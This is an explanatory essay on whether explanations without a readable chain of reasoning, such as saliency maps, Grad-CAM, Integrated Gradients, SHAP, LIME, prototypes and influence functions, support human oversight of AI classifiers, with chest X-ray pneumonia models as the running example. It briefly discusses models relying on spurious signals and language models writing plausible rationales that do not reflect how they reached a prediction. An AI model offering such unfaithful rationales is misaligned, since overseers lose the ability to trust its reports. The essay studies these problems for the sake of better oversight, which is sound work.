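# Can explanations that lack a human-followable chain of reasoning support oversight of AI?

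## What are these explanations, and what does oversight need from them?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for, or at least evidence about, the outputs of AI systems. It exists because most modern systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions of numerical operations that nobody can read as an argument. A few of the explanations researchers have devised set out steps from input to conclusion. Most only mark the parts of the input that mattered, show similar cases, or describe a change that would have altered the result. People who supervise AI systems often have only explanations like these.

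### One X-ray, four explanations

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) might flag a chest X-ray for pneumonia. The radiologist sees the label and a score, say 82%, and the software could add any of four explanations.

The most common kind of explanation is a heat map, such as one laid over a chest X-ray with its warmest colours on a patch low in the right lung. The colours represent attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature, word or pixel contributed to one output. A heat map of attributions over an image or text is called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, one of the methods radiologists encounter most often, calculates its scores from the network's gradients.

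The software could instead show three past X-rays of patients who had pneumonia. This is an example-based explanation, which uses similar cases, typical cases (prototypes) or influential training examples rather than feature scores. *CheXtriev* (2026) presents a search system for chest X-rays that could supply such cases. For one film with an enlarged heart shadow, the first three films it retrieved had the same finding and the fourth was a mismatch. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output (influence functions are the best-known method), and the films that contributed most to the verdict may not look much like this patient's.

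A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Here it would be the same film with the patch faded so that the score falls below the threshold. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a way to make such images from the classifier alone. It leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for auditing a model.

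The last kind of explanation is a written series of steps, such as "There is an opacity low in the right lung. Air-filled bronchi stand out inside it, so the air spaces around them have filled. The lung has kept its volume, which makes collapse unlikely. Filled air spaces without collapse, in a patient with a fever, point to pneumonia." This is a readable chain of reasoning, which is an ordered series of steps from input to conclusion that a person can inspect one by one. The system in *MAGDA* (2024) works roughly this way, with one software agent listing the findings in the image and a second reasoning in writing from that list to a yes or no for each disease. A language model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists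 such text with CT and MRI cases, on the idea that a physician can check the steps against what she already knows.

The heat map, the similar films and the counterfactual all lack three things that the written steps have: order, intermediate conclusions and a rule linking the evidence to the verdict. A heat map shows every region at once, without marking one as the reason for looking at another. It also gives no intermediate claim between the pixels and the word "pneumonia", such as that the patch is an opacity or that the air spaces have filled. The same highlighted patch would fit pneumonia, a collapsed segment or fluid, so the reader has to supply the reason for choosing pneumonia. The three past films don't show how they resemble the new one. The similarity could be the opacity, or that they all came from a portable machine. The counterfactual comes closest to a rule, since it shows that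 the model drops the flag if this patch is faded. But that holds for one film and one edit, and the radiologist can't tell from it which property of the patch mattered. If she disagrees with the written chain, she can identify the wrong step, whereas she can only agree or disagree with the other explanations as a whole.

An explanation with readable steps can still be false about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects to see. The two differ when a model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. According to the review, pneumonia models have relied on signs of portable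 imaging and of the particular hospital, and models for collapsed lung have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. If a model used the drain, a heat map centred on the drain would be faithful and very informative, though implausible. A heat map centred on the lung would look like a good explanation but misrepresent what the model used. The review raises the same concern about written rationales, since a language model may produce a plausible one that doesn't reflect how it arrived at the prediction.

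Explanations also differ in scope and in whether they are built into the model. The four explanations of the X-ray are local, because each concerns one output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the features that raise its pneumonia score across ten thousand patients. The heat map is also post hoc, meaning that software computes it after training, for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a short scoring sheet that adds points for fever, cough and opacity. Post-hoc methods dominate in radiology, according to the review, because many of the tools in use are black boxes. An explanation built into the model may still lack steps that a reader can follow. Some networks classify a film by its similarity to prototypes they have learned, so the explanation is part of the calculation, but it gives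 the reader a resemblance rather than a chain of reasoning.

### What overseers do

Oversight means that people monitor an AI system to detect faults and wrong outputs, and are able to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight must be deliberate, with people assigned to it and trained for it, and that its success is measured by how much it reduces harm.

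An explanation can supply only part of this. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. Explanations bear on the knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues say only that suitable ones could "arguably" improve it. No heat map helps a radiologist whose software will not let her overrule the flag. Even the knowledge does not follow automatically from the display, since on Gaube and colleagues' account the overseer has to notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly once it is available. (Correct interpretation is also among the abilities that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of overseers, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists feature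 importance, counterfactuals and examples as tools for it.)

A human signature does not amount to oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, a person who must act before the process can yield a decision, from a switch, a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs without her. They count only the switch as an overseer, and only if she has the preparation and the means to reduce the risk. A radiologist who must sign every report is a gate, and she could sign them all without looking. Often the same radiologist has to be both, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem because working inside a process can make her lose the distance she needs to judge it. One of their remedies is an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many cases.

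Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In medicine, for example, a radiologist corrects one report in real time, a system designer watches for drift and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A slightly different division, into debugging, checking and accountability, is more useful for judging explanations. Each involves a different person making a different decision.

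Debugging is finding and repairing faults in the model itself. A developer does this, or a safety officer who follows the system over months. They decide whether to release the model, retrain it, restrict it to certain patients or withdraw it. An explanation would have to point to a possible fault that the accuracy figures don't reveal, for instance that pneumonia scores go up when an X-ray shows the marks of a portable machine. It doesn't need to be right every time. They have thousands of labelled X-rays and time to test a hunch, so one good lead among several bad ones may well be worth the effort.

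Checking is deciding whether to accept or reject one particular output. A radiologist does this when a classifier flags a finding on an X-ray, and she must decide without a reference label and with other films waiting. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on other X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the flags were false alarms by the reference labels. At such rates, a radiologist can neither accept every flag nor ignore them all. These were research models covering twelve findings, including pneumonia, so the figures are not error rates for commercial products.

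To support oversight, an explanation has to lead a reviewer to reject more of the AI's wrong flags without rejecting more of its correct ones. If it only makes flags more convincing, it adds to over-reliance, which is accepting an AI output that is wrong. A more demanding standard is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Whether an explanation meets these standards may depend heavily on verifiability, the degree to which it lets a person confirm that an output is correct with less effort than doing the task herself.

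Accountability means that a named party must justify a decision to someone who can contest it and obtain a remedy. Suppose the flag was wrong and the patient took a week of unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital, the radiologist or the vendor has to answer for it, and a complaints board or a court decides whether the justification holds. An explanation matters here only if it affects that ruling or at least gives the patient a reason that she or her expert could show to be false or irrelevant, and a heatmap on the film gives her little to dispute.

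There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), people are typically morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and understood the situation well enough. The paper discusses an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. A radiologist with a map she cannot interpret may be in a similar position.

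An explanation can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the film. For one of their two classifiers, the maps for five of six findings were less concentrated at Stanford than at the training hospital. A safety officer monitoring many films could notice such a shift, but she could not tell from it whether accuracy had fallen. For individual flags at the training hospital, the same measure was close to chance at separating right from wrong. It scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance, while the distance between the model's output and its threshold scored 0.646. In Hanoi the scores were 0.618 for the measure and 0.685 for the distance. The test used an automatic score and no radiologist judged the maps, so we don't know what a trained reader would learn from them.

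Written steps can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a language model diagnosed pneumonia from the marks of a portable machine and then wrote the four steps about opacity and lung volume. The radiologist could check each step against the film and, if they held, would have good reason to accept the diagnosis. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions, though it allows that faithful explanations may well help with debugging. A developer who read the same steps would learn nothing about the fault and might stop looking for it. The hospital would also be giving the patient a reason that played no part in the model's diagnosis.

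Writers disagree about these explanations partly because they have different uses in mind. Some consider them useful evidence when people handle them with care, and *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends them against doubts about their reliability. Fok and Weld hold that explanations help with single decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues, 2021) warns that post-hoc explanations of black boxes mislead people by giving them a false impression of understanding. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues for relying on testing instead, though *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk by Ghassemi, still gives explanations a role in auditing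 and monitoring.

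## How are they computed, and what do they leave out?

Several of the best-known attribution methods, on common settings, can give identical scores for two models that behave differently. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two pneumonia models that read two features, $x_1$ for an opacity on the chest X-ray and $x_2$ for a fever, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Model A outputs 1 (a flag) only if the patient has both, so its formula is $x_1x_2$. Model B outputs 1 if the patient has either, so its formula is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Both models flag a patient with an opacity and a fever, the input (1,1), and for this patient the methods give each feature the same score in both models. But if the fever goes down, B still flags the patient and A does not. B also flags every patient with a fever and a clear X-ray, which the hospital would presumably want to know before buying it.

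### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution is a derivative. For a model $f$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a network produces this number for every pixel at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such gradients to draw saliency maps for image classifiers.

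The gradient of model A is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is (1,1) for this patient. The gradient of B is $(1-x_2, 1-x_1)$, which is (0,0). The gradients distinguish the models and correctly describe the effect of small changes. But as an explanation of why B raised the flag, two zeros suggest that neither feature mattered, even though removing both would take the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the same problem with a single feature. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though only the input could have raised the output. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, a common variant, doesn't help with the two pneumonia models. The scores then add up to 2 for A and 0 for B, although both models output 1.

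Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, moves the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern, such as part of an object. For a class with score $y$, the software takes four steps:

1. It calculates the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $M^k$.
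2. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map: $w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\partial y/\partial M^k_{ij}$.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up and sets negative results to zero: $\max(0,\ \sum_k w_k M^k)$.
4. It enlarges the resulting grid and lays it over the image.

A large weight means that more of the pattern would raise the class score. The third step discards any region that counted against the class, so a radiologist looking at a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia sees none of the network's evidence for a healthy lung. The grid is also coarse. It is 14 by 14 in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each cell covers a 16-pixel square of an image 224 pixels wide. They note that the map easily located a cat but didn't make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat", so they combined it with a finer pixel-level method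 that highlighted the stripes and ears. If the opacity and the fever were two cells of a single feature map, Grad-CAM would colour both cells for model A and leave the map blank for model B, much as the plain gradient does.

### Comparing the patient with a baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around flat spots by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at it. The analyst first picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance the feature has travelled:

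$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the route covered so far. In practice, developers usually replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the output for this input minus the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets developers check whether they have used enough points.

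With (0,0) as the baseline, the path to the patient runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Model A's gradient for each feature is $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Model B's is $1-\alpha$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5. The integral keeps only these averages, so both models get the scores (0.5, 0.5), even though each feature matters more in A as the other increases and less in B.

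Shapley values arrive at the same scores through a different calculation. They come from game theory, as a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. The idea is to start with no features, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. Because the change depends on which features are already there, the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

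$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

$S$ runs over every set of features that doesn't include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in the set, and $d$ is the total number of features. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

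In model A, the first feature included adds 0 and the second adds 1, and in model B this is reversed. The opacity comes first in one order and the fever in the other, so every score is again 0.5.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of its $d$ features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this is generally infeasible beyond 20 features. SHAP software therefore estimates the values by regression or by sampling some of the orders in which features can be added, although a faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

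Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

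### Fitting a simpler model

LIME needs no gradients and works on any model that returns an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it for text, images and tables of features. For an X-ray, the software would divide the film into patches of similar pixels, make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear formula $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that remain, and copies closer to the original count for more:

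$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the original film $x$ and an altered copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the formula so that a person can read it. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. In 2016, this took about ten minutes per image for a large network.

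The two pneumonia models have only four possible inputs, so the fit can use all of them. If each input counts equally and the formula includes a constant, the fit gives $-0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ for model A and $0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ for model B. Only the constants differ, so a bar chart of the coefficients would look identical for both models. Each formula is off from its model's output by 0.25 on all four inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing that to the user. A radiologist would then at least know that the bars leave something out, but she still couldn't tell which model she had, because the error is the same for both.

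LIME also can't show a cause that its patches don't represent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual patches can't explain the label. If a pneumonia model relied on the overall exposure of X-rays from a portable machine, LIME couldn't show that either.

### What the scores keep and what they lose

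The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly show that the two features together raised the output by 1 compared with a patient who has neither, and that they contributed equally. Completeness makes the size of a score meaningful. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists another property, that an input with no effect on the function gets a score of zero. A radiologist who thought the software used only the film could learn from the scores that it also used the patient's temperature.

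The first loss is the interaction, meaning the way one feature's effect depends on another. For two features it takes one extra number to describe:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It equals 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so the hospital could use it to tell the models apart. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients that score pairs of features. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, not counting combinations of three, and a reader would have to work out for herself what their scores mean together.

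The scores also leave out the order of the steps by which the model reached its conclusion. Shapley values do involve orders, but these are the orders in which the analyst adds features, not the order of calculations inside the network, and the method averages over all of them.

Attributions leave out intermediate conclusions for a more basic reason. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input always receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. This requirement, which they call implementation invariance, is sensible if scores shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of the wiring. But suppose one network first detects an opacity, then rules out a collapsed lung, and then takes the fever into account, while a second goes straight from pixels and temperature to the same answers. A method that meets the requirement has to give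 both networks the same scores, so the scores can't show the first network's intermediate steps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they haven't dealt with interactions or with the network's logic.

### How the analyst's choices change the result

The baseline (0,0) compares the patient with someone who has neither an opacity nor a fever. An analyst could instead compare her with someone who has an opacity but no fever, which makes the baseline (1,0). For model A, Integrated Gradients then gives (0, 1), as Sarpong and Commey show with the same function. The opacity gets no credit because both patients have it, and the fever gets all of it. For model B the scores become (0, 0), because its output was already 1 without the fever. The two models therefore get different scores with this baseline, although they got the same scores with (0,0). Neither set of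 scores is wrong, because each is relative to a different baseline.

The choice of baseline can matter a great deal with images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because black means there is no object. On an X-ray, black also means air. The formula for Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that is already black scores zero however the network uses it. When a lung collapses, the air that has escaped around it shows up as a dark area, and a black baseline would leave much of that area uncoloured even if the network relied on it. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives from earlier work, including the average image, a blurred copy of the input, and an average over many training images. Each defines the absence of a feature differently.

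Shapley values have the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a film has the hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't. Half of all films have the tag, and exactly those films also show the marks of a portable machine. For a film with both, the output is 0.5 above the average, and Shapley values divide that 0.5 between the two features. Filling in a missing feature from a randomly chosen film, ignoring the features that are present, gives the tag 0.5 and the portable marks 0. Using only films that match the features still present gives each 0.25. The portable marks then get half the credit even though the model never uses them, because they always appear with the tag and so predict the output equally well.

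Researchers disagree about which option is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, one group recommends the first for almost all uses because the second treats correlation as cause. Another prefers the second because the first tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a tag without the portable marks. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the second option but allow an approximation that treats features as independent, which amounts to the first. For debugging, the first seems clearly more useful, since a developer wants to know which features the model itself uses.

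In LIME, the corresponding choice is the size of the neighbourhood. With equal weights, both models got coefficients of 0.5. With the distance-based weights that Ribeiro and colleagues use, and straight-line distance between inputs, each coefficient becomes $1/(1+a)$ for model A and $a/(1+a)$ for model B, where $a=e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ and $\sigma$ sets the neighbourhood's size. If $\sigma$ is 1, the coefficients are about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. As $\sigma$ shrinks, they approach the plain gradients, 1 and 0. As it grows, both approach 0.5. So the fever could seem to matter to model B moderately, slightly or not at all, depending on a setting that few radiologists would see.

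| Method and setting | Model A (needs both) | Model B (needs either) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1,0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LIME, all four inputs weighted equally | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, distance-based weights, $\sigma=1$ | (0.73, 0.73) | (0.27, 0.27) |
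| Output after removing either feature | 0 | 1 |

The explanation also depends on the scale used for the classifier's output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that an analyst can fit LIME to the classifier's probabilities or to its logits, the unbounded scores from which the network calculates them. Suppose a film has a pneumonia probability of 99%, and two patches each add 3 to the logit. On the logit scale, greying out each patch subtracts 3. On the probability scale, greying out one patch lowers the figure to 83%, and greying out the second lowers it to 20%, so one patch seems nearly enough to support the diagnosis. Logits give a tidier fit, but the radiologist sees a probability on her screen and would have to translate an explanation given in logits.

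With so many choices, different methods often rank features differently for the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heat map should state the baseline and other settings with it. That information would help a developer, who can rerun the method with another baseline, but it is of little use to a radiologist who has only one map.

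### Similar cases, prototypes and influential examples

With example-based methods, too, someone has to decide what counts as close. The simplest method is a nearest-neighbour search, which returns the training examples with the smallest distance to the new one:

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ is a training example and $h$ turns an image into a list of numbers. If $h$ returns the raw pixels, the search finds films with similar pixel values and does not use the model. If $h$ returns the values in the network's last hidden layer, the search finds films that the network represents similarly.

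Past cases can sometimes show what attributions miss. Suppose the training data for each pneumonia model contain one patient of every type. For the patient with both an opacity and a fever, the closest case in either dataset is the earlier patient with both. The next closest are the patients with only one of these features, who are labelled "no pneumonia" in A's data and "pneumonia" in B's. A radiologist who saw those two cases with their labels could work out how the models differ. She could not do so if the display showed only the best match, or only cases with the same diagnosis. Real films differ in thousands of ways, so she would rarely find a similar case that differs in just one relevant respect.

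Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe how one prototype network, ProtoPNet, identifies birds. During training it learns ten prototypes per species, each of which corresponds to a patch of some training photograph. To classify a new photograph, the network converts it into a grid of values, finds the patch closest to each prototype, and turns the distance $d$ into a similarity score:

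$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The score is near zero for a distant patch and large for a close one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds the results for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. The reader can follow this sum exactly, which isn't true of a heat map computed afterwards, but an ordinary neural network produces the similarity scores that go into it.

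Influence functions start from a different question, namely how the model would have turned out if one training example had counted for more or less. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer it but take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer with a formula from statistics:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

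$L$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure outputs, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, the gradient of the training loss, describes how the loss on training example $z$ responds to each parameter. It is large when the model fits that example badly, so unusual cases tend to have a strong pull.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, which measures how steeply the average loss over all the training examples curves as the parameters move. Its inverse shrinks the pull in directions where the rest of the data resist and lets it through where they don't.
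- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})$, the gradient of the test loss, converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the new case.

A positive result means that giving $z$ more weight would increase the loss on the new case, so $z$ was harmful, and a negative result means it helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses this sign convention, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

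Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same recovery time for everyone, the average of five past patients who took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days. It predicts 4 days. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1. A new patient recovers in 3 days, so the gradient of the test loss is 4 − 3 = 1. For the patient who took 10 days, the gradient of the training loss is 4 − 10 = −6, and the influence is −(1 × 1 × −6) = 6. Her data was harmful because it pulled the prediction away from 3. The patient who took 4 days has an influence of zero because the model predicts her recovery time exactly.

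To estimate the effect of deleting an example, Koh and Liang reverse the sign and divide by the number of examples. In the small model, deleting the 10-day patient should lower the prediction by 6/5 = 1.2 days, to 2.8. The true average of the other four is 2.5. The estimate understates the drop because it extends a straight line from the current parameters. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), on models for the Ariel space telescope, notes that such estimates can drift from the true effect as influence grows. The error shrinks quickly with more data. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest point. Neural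 networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, so the accuracy of their estimates needs to be tested separately.

The formula is also hard to use for checking, because the test loss depends on the correct answer, which the radiologist doesn't have. Analysts can substitute the model's own predicted label or, as in the work for the Ariel telescope, measure the influence on the prediction instead of the loss. Both methods identify the films that pushed the model towards its prediction, but neither can separate helpful films from harmful ones, because that requires knowing whether the prediction was right.

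The choice of similarity measure matters as much here as the baseline does for attributions. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi et al., 2020) compared fourteen measures by how often the top training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. Distance between pixels scored 0.615 and distance in the last hidden layer scored 0.880. The best measure, at 0.996, was the cosine similarity of the two loss gradients, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The dot product of the same gradients, which keeps the lengths, scored 0.701. Much of the difference seems to come from badly fitted training examples, whose long gradients put them near the top of many lists. *RelatIF* (2020) proposes a relative version of influence that removes the length in a similar way. This version scored 0.779, compared with 0.372 for standard influence functions.

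Influence functions can score low on that test and still be correct, because the test favours examples that look sensible to a user, and influential examples don't always. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart and found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. A search by similarity would have counted that image as support. The harmful 7 is the more useful result for a developer looking for faults in the data, but a radiologist who saw its equivalent next to a pneumonia flag would probably be puzzled.

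Each of these measures reduces the comparison to a single number, so the reader still has to guess how two cases are alike. Nauta and colleagues show how easily that guess can go wrong. One of their prototypes is a greenish patch from a photograph of a spotted catbird, and the network scored it as highly similar to a differently coloured patch from another species. The network had matched the dotted pattern and colour was unimportant, though a person would probably expect the prototype to stand for green.

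They found this out by altering the test photograph. Their software changes one property at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture), runs the network again and records how far the similarity score falls. If shifting the hue barely lowers the score, hue wasn't the reason for the match. This supplies some of the missing information, but only for the properties that someone thought to vary. For an X-ray, the properties varied would have to include the marks of a portable machine, and a developer who already suspected those could test for them directly.

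Koh and Liang offer something comparable for influence functions. A second formula estimates how changing the pixels of a training film would affect the loss on the new case, which identifies the parts of that film that mattered most. The radiologist would have to interpret the resulting heat map like any other.

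## Are they accurate, and do accurate ones help people understand the model?

An attribution changes with the method's settings, so a developer needs a way to tell whether a given heat map describes the model at all. She can't compare it with the true reasons for the output, because nobody knows them. Researchers have instead looked for tests that a faithful map should pass.

### Scrambling the model

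In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known test. A developer makes a heat map, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and measured how closely each new map resembled the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. If its maps matched those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps couldn't reflect any real connection between images and labels.

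Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that Selvaraju and colleagues used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, also failed.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, although the plus and minus signs of the scores had become random almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the shape of the image shows through whatever the gradient is. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. On a chest X-ray, the ribs and the border of the heart could stand out in such a map even if the network hadn't used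 them, and a radiologist couldn't tell from the map whether it had.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced these failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map would then highlight it for both the trained and untrained networks. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed, as did plain gradients. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a fairer version of the test may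 be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the usual similarity score is close to its minimum when both maps are unrelated noise, so a method can do well by being noisy, and plain gradients are noisy. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map will leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling. They also blurred the regions with the highest scores and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

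Researchers still use the scrambling test, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits the similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a crop-disease model and reports rank correlations between the maps before and after scrambling. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomised. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, stayed at 0.75 and dropped to about 0.3 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure, though by Binder and colleagues' argument some of the similarity may be legitimate. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. If a faithful method can fail it, even "necessary" seems too strong, and a failure is best treated as a reason to run a second test.

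### Agreeing with the radiologist

Medical researchers have often compared heat maps with the regions that radiologists mark on the same images. In 2022, Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this for seven saliency methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They also had a second group of radiologists mark the X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate of the seven methods, but all of them located the findings significantly worse than the second group did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, probably in part because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse.

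This result matters to a hospital that wants software to show where a disease is, but it is much weaker evidence about faithfulness. The radiologists marked the disease, whereas a faithful map of a model that relies on chest drains would mark the drains. A poor match could mean that the method misrepresents the model or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and a method that highlights conspicuous structures for any model could still produce a good match. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM's, although they depended less on what the classifier had learned.

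### When methods disagree

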